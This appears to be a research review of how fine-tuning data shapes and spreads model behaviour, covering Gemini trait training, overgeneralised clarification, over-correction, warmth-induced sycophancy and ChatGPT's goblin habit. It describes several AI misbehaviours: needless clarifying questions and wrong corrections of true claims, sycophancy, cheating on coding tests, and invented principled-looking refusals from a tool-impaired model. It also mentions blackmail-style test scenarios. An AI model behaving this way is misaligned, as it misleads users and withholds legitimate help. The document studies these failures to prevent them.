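The team started with a "traits document", a short list of traits it wanted Gemini to have, and used it to produce two kinds of synthetic data. The first was Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini has the traits. The second was chats in which the assistant shows a trait without naming it.

The team generated the chats with Gemini 3.1 Pro, using much the same steps as for Anthropic's difficult-advice dataset, but with the relevant trait instead of the constitution in the system prompt. It also helped to add a step in which a model answered each user's message with no mention of the trait. If that answer was full of platitudes, the message probably needed changing so that a good reply had to deal with the details. Finally, a grading model discarded unrealistic or poor examples, and another filter removed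 near-duplicates.

The team mixed the synthetic chats with Gemini 3 Flash's ordinary SFT data in varying proportions. Most runs started from the pretrained model or from a copy already trained on the documents.

### Tests unlike the training data

Every synthetic chat was a single request for difficult advice and a single reply, so the team chose four tests that differed in format or subject. In the test closest to confronting a user, Gemini plays a therapist, and another model plays a client with delusions who tries to get the therapist to confirm them. The client's claims escalate, so the therapist has to hold its position over many turns, which the training data never demonstrated.

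Another test gives Gemini tools and a strong incentive to break a constraint to meet a target. A third puts it in charge of emails and threatens its goals or its autonomy, as in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. In the last test, an auditor model has five turns to make Gemini violate one of the traits, and decides before each turn whether to press harder, ease off or change its approach.

Training on the chats improved results on all four tests, with gains the team calls mild to significant. The documents helped on most of the tests, and often added to the gains from the chats. General chat quality and programming ability stayed mostly the same. The audit is weaker evidence than the other tests because the team used it to refine its method, though the team thought this carried less risk of overfitting than tuning on a fixed test.

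The documents were much better than the chats at teaching Gemini to state the traits when asked an abstract question, such as "What are three important values?" But early models trained on documents could recall the traits without reliably showing them in conversation.

The team also tried preference training, pairing each good answer with one that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written without the trait in its prompt. A standard method mostly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely instead of making the good ones more likely. A bounded version was sometimes slightly better than SFT but harder to keep stable, and the team concluded that it wasn't worth using.

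### Why the model asked about 1 + 1

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, so it is reasonable to teach them to ask. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to have "appropriate agency", so the team generated examples in which a user left out something important and the assistant asked for it. Each example was sensible on its own, but the assistant asked for clarification in all of them.

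According to the team, a model that sees too many examples of the form "if X, do Y" can reduce its loss by learning to always do Y. Suppose a small dataset has 100 vague requests, such as "Book me a table" with no time or place, and the assistant asks a question each time. The model might learn to always ask, to ask unless the user has posed a simple factual question, or to ask only when necessary information is missing. Assume each rule gives probability 0.95 to the choice it favours. The table shows the average loss on the choice between asking and answering.

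| Training examples | Always ask | Ask unless it is a simple question | Ask if information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 vague requests | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The same, plus 20 simple questions with direct answers | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The same, plus 20 requests that only look vague, with direct answers | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

If the data contains only the vague requests, all three rules fit it equally well, so it doesn't teach the model to restrict its questions. That alone doesn't make the model ask everywhere. But the model uses the same parameters for vague and clear requests, so each training step that makes asking more likely after a vague request can also make it more likely after a clear one, and no example corrects this.

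Twenty simple questions are enough to rule out always asking, but not the middle rule, which also predicts direct answers to simple questions. To rule that out, the developer needs near misses, which are requests that resemble vague ones but don't call for a question. For example, "Shorten it" would be ambiguous in a conversation with three drafts, but it is a near miss when there is only one draft it could refer to.

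Contrasting examples like these can be a minority of the training examples. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes training with one unambiguous request for every three ambiguous ones, to stop the model from finding several meanings in requests that have only one.

### Near misses in a real dataset

*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) reports a controlled experiment at IBM on how much near misses matter. The researchers fine-tuned a model with about 3 billion parameters to decide whether a user's last message needs a clarifying question. The training data contained 967 ambiguous queries, 1,800 plainly clear ones and 742 near misses. In one near miss, a user asks when "this division" offers its services, having said earlier that they work in the Northeast division. The researchers also trained a copy of the model on the same data without the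 near misses. The table gives the percentage of test queries that each copy classified correctly.

| Test queries | Trained with near misses | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 84.6 | 97.1 |
| Plainly clear | 98.5 | 97.5 |
| Near misses | 87.3 | 35.4 |

The 1,800 plainly clear examples kept both copies from asking about plainly clear queries. But the copy trained without near misses asked needless questions about almost two thirds of the near misses in the test. Training on near misses cut needless questions over the whole test from 56 to 13, but it also made the model fail to ask about 16 of the 104 ambiguous queries instead of 3.

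Removing the near misses also raised the ambiguous share of the training data from 28% to 35%. Under the weighting formula for an ideal learner, that increase would multiply the odds of asking by only 1.4, but the odds of asking on near misses rose about twelvefold. The change in proportions therefore can't explain much of the result.

Generating the main examples can also produce near misses. The IBM team had a language model write queries that were meant to be ambiguous, but reviewers found that the conversation made the meaning of many of them clear, so these became near misses. Labelling near misses takes some care. Two annotators disagreed on 4 of 80 test examples, and all four were near misses.

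Without such training, current models can ask for clarification too often or too rarely. When He and colleagues prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to ask only when a query was ambiguous, it still asked for clarification on about 28% of the plainly clear queries and 52% of the near misses. GPT-4o rarely asked needlessly, but it failed to ask about more than half of the ambiguous queries.

Google DeepMind mixes in ordinary SFT data, which contains many simple questions with direct answers, so this should stop a model from asking about 1 + 1. The IBM result suggests that it would help less with near misses, which are presumably uncommon in ordinary data. The team doesn't say whether the model that asked about 1 + 1 had trained on any ordinary data, or how much.

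### Too much correction

Confrontation can spread in the same way. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, whose developers released all its training data, in *Chunky Post-Training*. About 250 of the training examples correct a false premise about an invention, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also rejected true premises in the same format. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he didn't invent it.

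Retraining the model with added examples of accepting true claims about inventions made these mistakes less common, as did removing some of the corrections. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so the contrasting examples did little harm to the wanted behaviour here. This is perhaps because the model had already learned who invented what, whereas IBM's task required difficult judgements about context.

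The 250 examples belonged to a set of about 11,000 that taught Tülu 3 to push back against users. When the researchers left out the rest of that set, wrongful corrections became less common overall. So a tendency to correct people can come partly from examples that look nothing like the case where it causes problems.

Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with an emphasis on pushback, made a similar mistake. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", it said this was incorrect and the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The mistake depended on the exact wording. Over 20 attempts at each question, it rejected the true sum every time when asked "Is 2+5=7?" and never when asked "Isn't 2+5=7?" Claude's training data isn't public, so any link to the emphasis on pushback is only a guess.

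Later training may not remove such habits. Murray and colleagues found that preference training and reinforcement learning in Tülu 3 strengthened some unintended habits and weakened others, but generally didn't eliminate them. They also found failures in Claude models, which Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced. A developer who tests a model without its usual system prompt may therefore see more of these mistakes than users do.

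### Looking for patterns across a dataset

A reviewer who reads one example at a time can't tell that the assistant asks for clarification in all of them. Google DeepMind therefore added a procedure that examines a finished dataset in three steps:

1. **Scan.** A language model reads batches of transcripts and lists recurring patterns in their structure, rhetoric or behaviour.
2. **Cluster.** The lists are combined into one, keeping only patterns that turned up in more than one batch.
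3. **Autorate.** Each remaining pattern becomes an instruction for a grading model, which counts how often the pattern occurs in a larger sample. A broad count includes loose matches and a strict count only unmistakable ones.

A developer can't determine the right frequency of a behaviour from a count. Asking for clarification in every example is harmful if users also send clear requests, but the same count would be fine in a dataset with enough contrasting examples elsewhere. Gaps in the data may also be harder to find with the scan, since it picks out recurring patterns.

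Murray and colleagues' tool, TURF, works backwards from a trained model's mistake. It finds training responses with the same fault, then looks for a feature that their prompts share with the prompt that caused the mistake. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when users wrote formally, and TURF traced this to coding data full of elaborate wording. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. TURF connects a behaviour to what triggers it, which counting patterns alone doesn't do, but it needs a trained model that has already made the mistake, whereas Google DeepMind's procedure can catch a problem before training.

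### Did validating openings encourage delusions?

At one stage, Gemini was doing worse on the delusion test. The team ran its procedure and found that too many synthetic replies opened by validating the user's feelings. This seemed a plausible cause, because a therapist who starts by affirming a client's feelings may end up accepting the client's beliefs.

To test the idea, the team chose two patterns that each appeared in more than 20% of the data. One was the validating opening, and the other was a direct opening, where the first sentence agrees with or rejects the user's premise. For each pattern, the team removed the examples that contained it and retrained the model.

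Removing direct openings lowered their rate in the model's replies from 52% to 41%, and removing validating openings lowered theirs from 26% to 20%. But both filtered models had about the same delusion scores as the model trained on all the synthetic chats, and all three did much better than a model trained without synthetic chats.

The team takes this as some evidence against its first explanation, but the evidence is fairly weak. The filtered model still opened a fifth of its replies with validation, so the experiment shows only that a modest reduction made no visible difference. Filtering also removed everything else in those examples. If they taught Gemini to be firm as well as to validate feelings, the two effects of removing them could have cancelled out. Still, the model trained on the full set did well on the delusion test despite its many validating openings, so these openings can't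 be enough to make a model confirm delusions. A therapist can tell a client that an experience sounds frightening without agreeing that it happened.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an earlier post in the same series, helps explain why filtering changed so little. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from a public dataset. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026. It did not learn this doubt from the dataset's original answers, which other companies' models had written. For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the original ones removed the doubt, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The team thinks that related behaviour in the remaining examples still teaches the model to doubt the date,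 though it couldn't tell which examples were responsible.

A better test of the first explanation would therefore keep the examples and rewrite their opening sentences. Murray and colleagues made a similar edit for a simpler habit in Tülu 3, which often ended its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase accompanied 93% of such problems in its training data. When the researchers cut only the phrase from the training solutions, the model never used it. Emotional validation would be harder to edit out because it takes many forms, and Gemini's ordinary training data presumably contains some too.

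### What narrow data leaves out

If every synthetic example calls for a trait, the synthetic data leaves out many ordinary requests. The team found that training a finished chat model on synthetic data alone was much more likely to make its behaviour collapse in strange ways than mixing synthetic and ordinary data from the start.

The synthetic chats contained no tool calls, and when they weren't mixed with ordinary data, Gemini sometimes became worse at using tools. This can make a model look safer than it is. In the test where Gemini is tempted to break a constraint, a model that can't use its tools does no harm, and it may invent a reason for not acting that a grader mistakes for a principled refusal. Developers should therefore also check that the model can still complete harmless tasks with the same tools.

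Baines and colleagues found a similar loss when they taught models an invented version of Python. They first trained the models on documents about the language's unusual rules, then on programs that demonstrated four of the rules but not another four. After this second stage, the models followed the demonstrated rules more often and the others less often. The models may have forgotten the other rules, or learned from the programs that correct code doesn't need them.

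Training on documents was harder for the team than training on chats. The researchers worked for many weeks without a positive result, and the documents often severely damaged Gemini's abilities. Starting from the pretrained model seemed to help, perhaps because it had no chat skills for the documents to erase. But documents can describe good behaviour without teaching Gemini to open every reply the same way.

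Documents can have repetitive patterns of their own. In many of the early ones, a character criticised Gemini for something it had done, then suddenly realised that Gemini had been right. Others read like corporate publicity. The team told the generating model to avoid both patterns, and replaced the bare list of traits with a document that also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them. Such explanations could help limit a trait to the right situations, much as contrasting examples do in chats.

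The team did not test most of these recommendations separately. They are the biggest differences between the document sets that worked and those that didn't, so some may have made no difference. The team also advises developers with little money to save their best model for criticising and rewriting the examples. Anthropic's experiments give this some support, since leaving out the final rewrite of the difficult-advice data removed most of the data's benefit. However, Anthropic did not compare cheap and expensive models for rewriting.

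## When training spreads: warm models and ChatGPT's goblins

Gemini overused a behaviour that its training examples demonstrated. Fine-tuning can also change traits unrelated to the examples and spread a habit to contexts where it wasn't trained. In one study, models trained to sound warmer also made more factual errors. In another case, a reward meant for one optional ChatGPT personality seems to have made ChatGPT mention goblins in ordinary conversations too.

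### Warmer replies, more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer. The new replies had more empathy, informal language and validation, but the researchers told GPT-4o to keep the meaning and the facts. The Oxford team then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

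The warm models then answered questions with known answers. Their error rates were higher than the original models' by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must refer to particular models or conditions, since these averages are all lower. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.

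Warm models were also more sycophantic. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was already about 7 points without the suggestion, so roughly 4 points came from a greater tendency to go along with the user.

The models mostly kept their general abilities. Only the smallest scored lower on a broad test of knowledge, and all five refused harmful requests about as often as before. Warm replies were somewhat shorter, but adjusting for length barely reduced the increase in errors.

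To check whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would do the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the larger models on direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" rewrites. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. This points to warmth as the cause, although a concise style may suit factual questions, and the cold version of GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate than the warm one.

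Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this happens because warm language and accommodating behaviour tend to appear together in human text, since people often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting someone to protect a relationship. A model that learns to write warmly may therefore also become more accommodating. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

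### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from the conversations themselves. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One version of the data kept ChatGPT's replies, and another replaced them with warm rewrites. The table shows how each version changed the models' scores, in percentage points.

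| Test | Llama, unchanged | Llama, warm | Qwen3, unchanged | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek-R1, unchanged | DeepSeek-R1, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| Common misconceptions | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Medicine | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

The unchanged replies did about as much harm as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between long, varied conversations and single-question tests. An older ChatGPT wrote the replies, which may also have made them poor training data for newer models.

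The two studies may both be right about the models they tested. The Oxford team trained cold versions only of models with 32 billion parameters or more. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only small models and used almost ten times as many conversations. The Oxford model that lost general knowledge was the smallest, and it had no cold version.

The second study provides little evidence about sycophancy, because its models resisted the user's view in only 4% to 6% of cases before any fine-tuning, which left little room to get worse. But another of its experiments suggests that warmth can make models less honest. Shi and colleagues built a smaller dataset that matched the tests more closely and wrote two sets of replies for it. One was warm throughout, and the other fitted the tone to the task, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones for mistaken users and warm ones for people in distress.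 On a test of honesty under pressure, uniform warmth lowered the three models' scores by 23, 9 and 13 points, while the fitted tone changed them by −8, +20 and −6.

An informal follow-up by an independent researcher also points to warmth. The researcher collected 2,500 user questions, had GPT-4o answer them, and fine-tuned separate models on these plain answers, on warm versions of them, and on cold versions. In ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who became more and more delusional, the warm model did worse than the one trained on plain answers, and the cold model did better. Adding emojis to the plain answers made no clear difference.

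The researcher used only nine conversation scripts, however, and the models' replies seemed more alike when read than their scores implied. The researcher also had trouble reproducing the Oxford result on false beliefs. When the user asserted a wrong answer, the tested model got worse on about as many questions as it got better on. The researcher didn't have the original code or data, so the replication may have been flawed.

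### Creating a link between two behaviours

The Oxford hypothesis assumes that a model can learn from text that two behaviours go together, and that training one of them will then bring out the other. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested this by creating such links themselves. They invented three characters, each with two behaviours:

- Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees.
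- Quanquer is fascinated by quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity.
- Ducky explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

For each character, the researchers generated 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. They trained a model on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers showing only the first behaviour. For Ducky, these were explanations of science in the duck's voice, with nothing about friendship.

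After both stages, the models showed the second behaviour in 23% to 93% of their replies to relevant questions, depending on the character and the model. A model fine-tuned only to talk like a rubber duck began telling unhappy users to let their friendships go. After either stage alone, the models showed the second behaviour in 0% of replies, so a developer who tested the model between the stages would not have seen it.

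The link was fairly specific. When the researchers fine-tuned the document-trained Qwen model on a similar behaviour that the documents didn't mention, such as a love of cats or an interest in chemistry, the second behaviour appeared in at most 10% of replies, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the behaviour in the documents.

One possible explanation is Wang and colleagues' theory of competing concepts. An answer praising owls fits both "likes owls" and "is Acaciawl, who likes owls and acacias". Fine-tuning on such answers raises the support for both equally, so whichever had more support beforehand still has more afterwards. The documents increase the support for Acaciawl. Similarly, in the cheese experiment, documents determined which value a model took from the same chats.

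A model can also combine links from separate documents. The researchers added documents about a different character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates. A model trained on both sets and then trained to talk like a duck recommended whisky 64% of the time. No document mentioned ducks and whisky together, so someone searching the training data for the cause could easily miss it.

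These rates are weak evidence of how strong such links are in ordinary text, because the researchers' instructions for the documents required the connection. They specified, for instance, that anyone who doesn't prefer owls has no particular favourite tree. Human writing connects warmth with agreement much more loosely, and nobody has shown that the warm models' errors arose this way.

The experiment suggests how a developer might weaken an unwanted link between behaviours. Training on the second behaviour also brought out the first for Acaciawl and Quanquer, but not for Ducky. Hahm and colleagues think this may be because the replies discouraging friendship were in plain prose, which trained the model away from the duck's voice. If a model associates disagreement with coldness, examples of warm disagreement might similarly weaken that link.

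### Goblins in ChatGPT

Training under one system prompt can also change what a model does under others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's increased use of "goblin" and "gremlin", which became noticeable in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked for the word to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

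The numbers still looked harmless, but the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that they were concentrated in Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as elsewhere, although a third of them appeared outside it.

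During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured creature words. OpenAI describes a five-step feedback loop and has more evidence for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style. | The company designed this reward and applied it only with the Nerdy prompt. |
| 2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a verbal habit. | In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward tended to score replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other replies to the same problem. |
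| 3. The model produces the habit more often. | Mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. |
| 4. Developers reuse the model's replies for SFT. | A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with these words. |
| 5. The model produces the habit more readily still. | GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4, even without the Nerdy personality. |

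The company measured the reward's preference and the parallel rise directly. It inferred that the first caused the second, writing that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy training. The inference is reasonable, but the post doesn't describe training a model without the reward to check whether the goblins still appeared.

The evidence for the last two steps is weaker. The post doesn't show whether the goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT data came from rewarded Nerdy replies, or how much those examples contributed to the increase. GPT-5.5 could also have picked up some of the habit directly from reinforcement learning.

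An ideal learner that trains on a fair sample of its own replies keeps a habit at its existing rate. The habit becomes more common if the sample contains too many replies that show it, or if replies from one context become examples for another. Suppose a chatbot mentions goblins in 8% of its Nerdy replies and 0.1% of its ordinary ones. If Nerdy replies make up 5% of the SFT data and appear there without the Nerdy prompt, the learner's ordinary rate rises to about 0.5%, five times what it was. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reused replies kept their original prompts.

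A chatbot trained to confront users could develop the same way. If developers train each new model on the previous one's sharpest objections and leave out the conversations where it rightly agreed, each generation may object more than the last.

### Removing the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Retiring the personality meant users saw fewer goblins, but this doesn't show that the underlying model had changed. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. For Codex, its coding tool, the company added an instruction to the prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it bans talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

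Filtering words out of the training data may not be enough to remove a quirk. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes training "student" models on the output of models that each had one of 14 planted quirks. Removing every explicit demonstration of the quirk from the data hardly changed how often the students admitted to having it. Admitting to a quirk is different from showing it, but dropping examples also failed to stop Google DeepMind's model from doubting the date. OpenAI's post gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the clean-up, so it doesn't show how well the filter worked.

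### Why some habits stay in one context

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the goblin problem on a small scale. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on replies that all included the word "Goblin", with the same system prompt in front of every example. They did this for each of 15 system prompts, then did the same for three other habits, including flattery and cheating on coding tests, which gave 120 fine-tuned models.

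How far a habit spread depended on the prompt used in training. When Qwen learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56% of replies under that prompt and 39% under other prompts. Habits learned under more distinctive prompts tended to stay confined to those prompts.

Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. If the training prompt produces something close to that persona, fine-tuning changes the part that all contexts share. To test this, they measured how much adding each prompt changed the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. Prompts that changed them more led to narrower habits, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

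This makes ChatGPT's goblins slightly puzzling, because Nerdy was a distinctive personality. In one of the experiments, a model that learned the habit under a "Playful Mentor" prompt largely kept it to that prompt, where its rate of goblins was 62 points higher than under others.

Earlier training may explain the difference. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins without a system prompt and then taught it flattery under another prompt, the flattery spread more widely, and the gap between the training prompt and other prompts shrank from 20.7 to 7.4 points. ChatGPT goes through many stages of training, which may similarly leave its personalities less separate than they look. Its goblins also came from reinforcement learning, while these experiments used SFT.

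The researchers also found a way to confine a habit. They added a term to the loss that penalises changes in how the model responds without the training prompt:

L = L_task + average KL(original model ‖ model in training)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case the two models' responses under the default prompt. With the extra term, Qwen's rate of goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. Mixing in the original model's replies from the default context worked just as well and doesn't require changing the loss.

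A developer who teaches a chatbot to confront users wants the opposite, because the behaviour should appear wherever a user has a bad plan. These results suggest using a general prompt, or none, in at least some of the examples. The penalty could even remove a behaviour the developer wants. When Zhao and colleagues used a version of it in reinforcement learning, cheating fell from 49.8% to 0.2% even under the training prompt, where the reward still favoured cheating.

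### Testing for effects nobody intended

A developer who trains one behaviour needs to measure others, and standard tests may miss the changes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of general ability but made more mistakes in conversation. The differences were larger when a sad remark or a mistaken belief was added to the same questions. It also helps to fine-tune a second model on the same conversations without the new behaviour. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether a drop in performance comes from the behaviour or from the data.

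One obvious check on a chatbot that confronts users is whether it can still support someone who deserves support. *FIGS* (2026) tests this in 500 conversations with eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A system prompt telling the models to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven also failed more often to validate users when validation was appropriate. On a smaller set of conversations, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still had this side effect in two of four models. Training could have stronger or weaker effects than these prompts.

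Some links between behaviours appear only after later fine-tuning, so a developer should repeat the tests after each stage. Prompting the model is an early check that takes less work. When Hahm and colleagues instructed their document-trained models to show the first behaviour, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of replies without further training. Before training a chatbot to disagree, a developer could instruct it to disagree and see what else changes.

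Testing also has to cover each context separately, because an average can hide a habit concentrated in one context. In the example where goblins appear in 8% of Nerdy replies and 0.1% of the rest, the overall rate is only 0.3% if 2.5% of all replies are Nerdy. The tests should include conversations with no system prompt, with each personality the product offers, and with tools.

Tracking a rare habit from one model to the next takes large samples. Suppose a phrase appears in 0.1% of one model's replies and 0.275% of its successor's, the same 175% rise that OpenAI found for "goblin". In 1,000 replies from each model, the developer would expect to see it about once and three times, a difference that could easily be chance. In 10,000 replies from each, the expected counts are 10 and 27 or 28, which is unlikely to be chance. If the rate rose by 175% in each of the next three generations, the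 phrase would appear in 5.7% of replies.

Few people would have thought to track mentions of goblins, but a developer could detect such habits by giving successive models the same prompts and comparing how often they use every word and common phrase. This would be less useful for a habit that takes many forms, such as objecting to sound plans. To detect that, a developer needs to test every new model on a fixed set of conversations in which the user is right.
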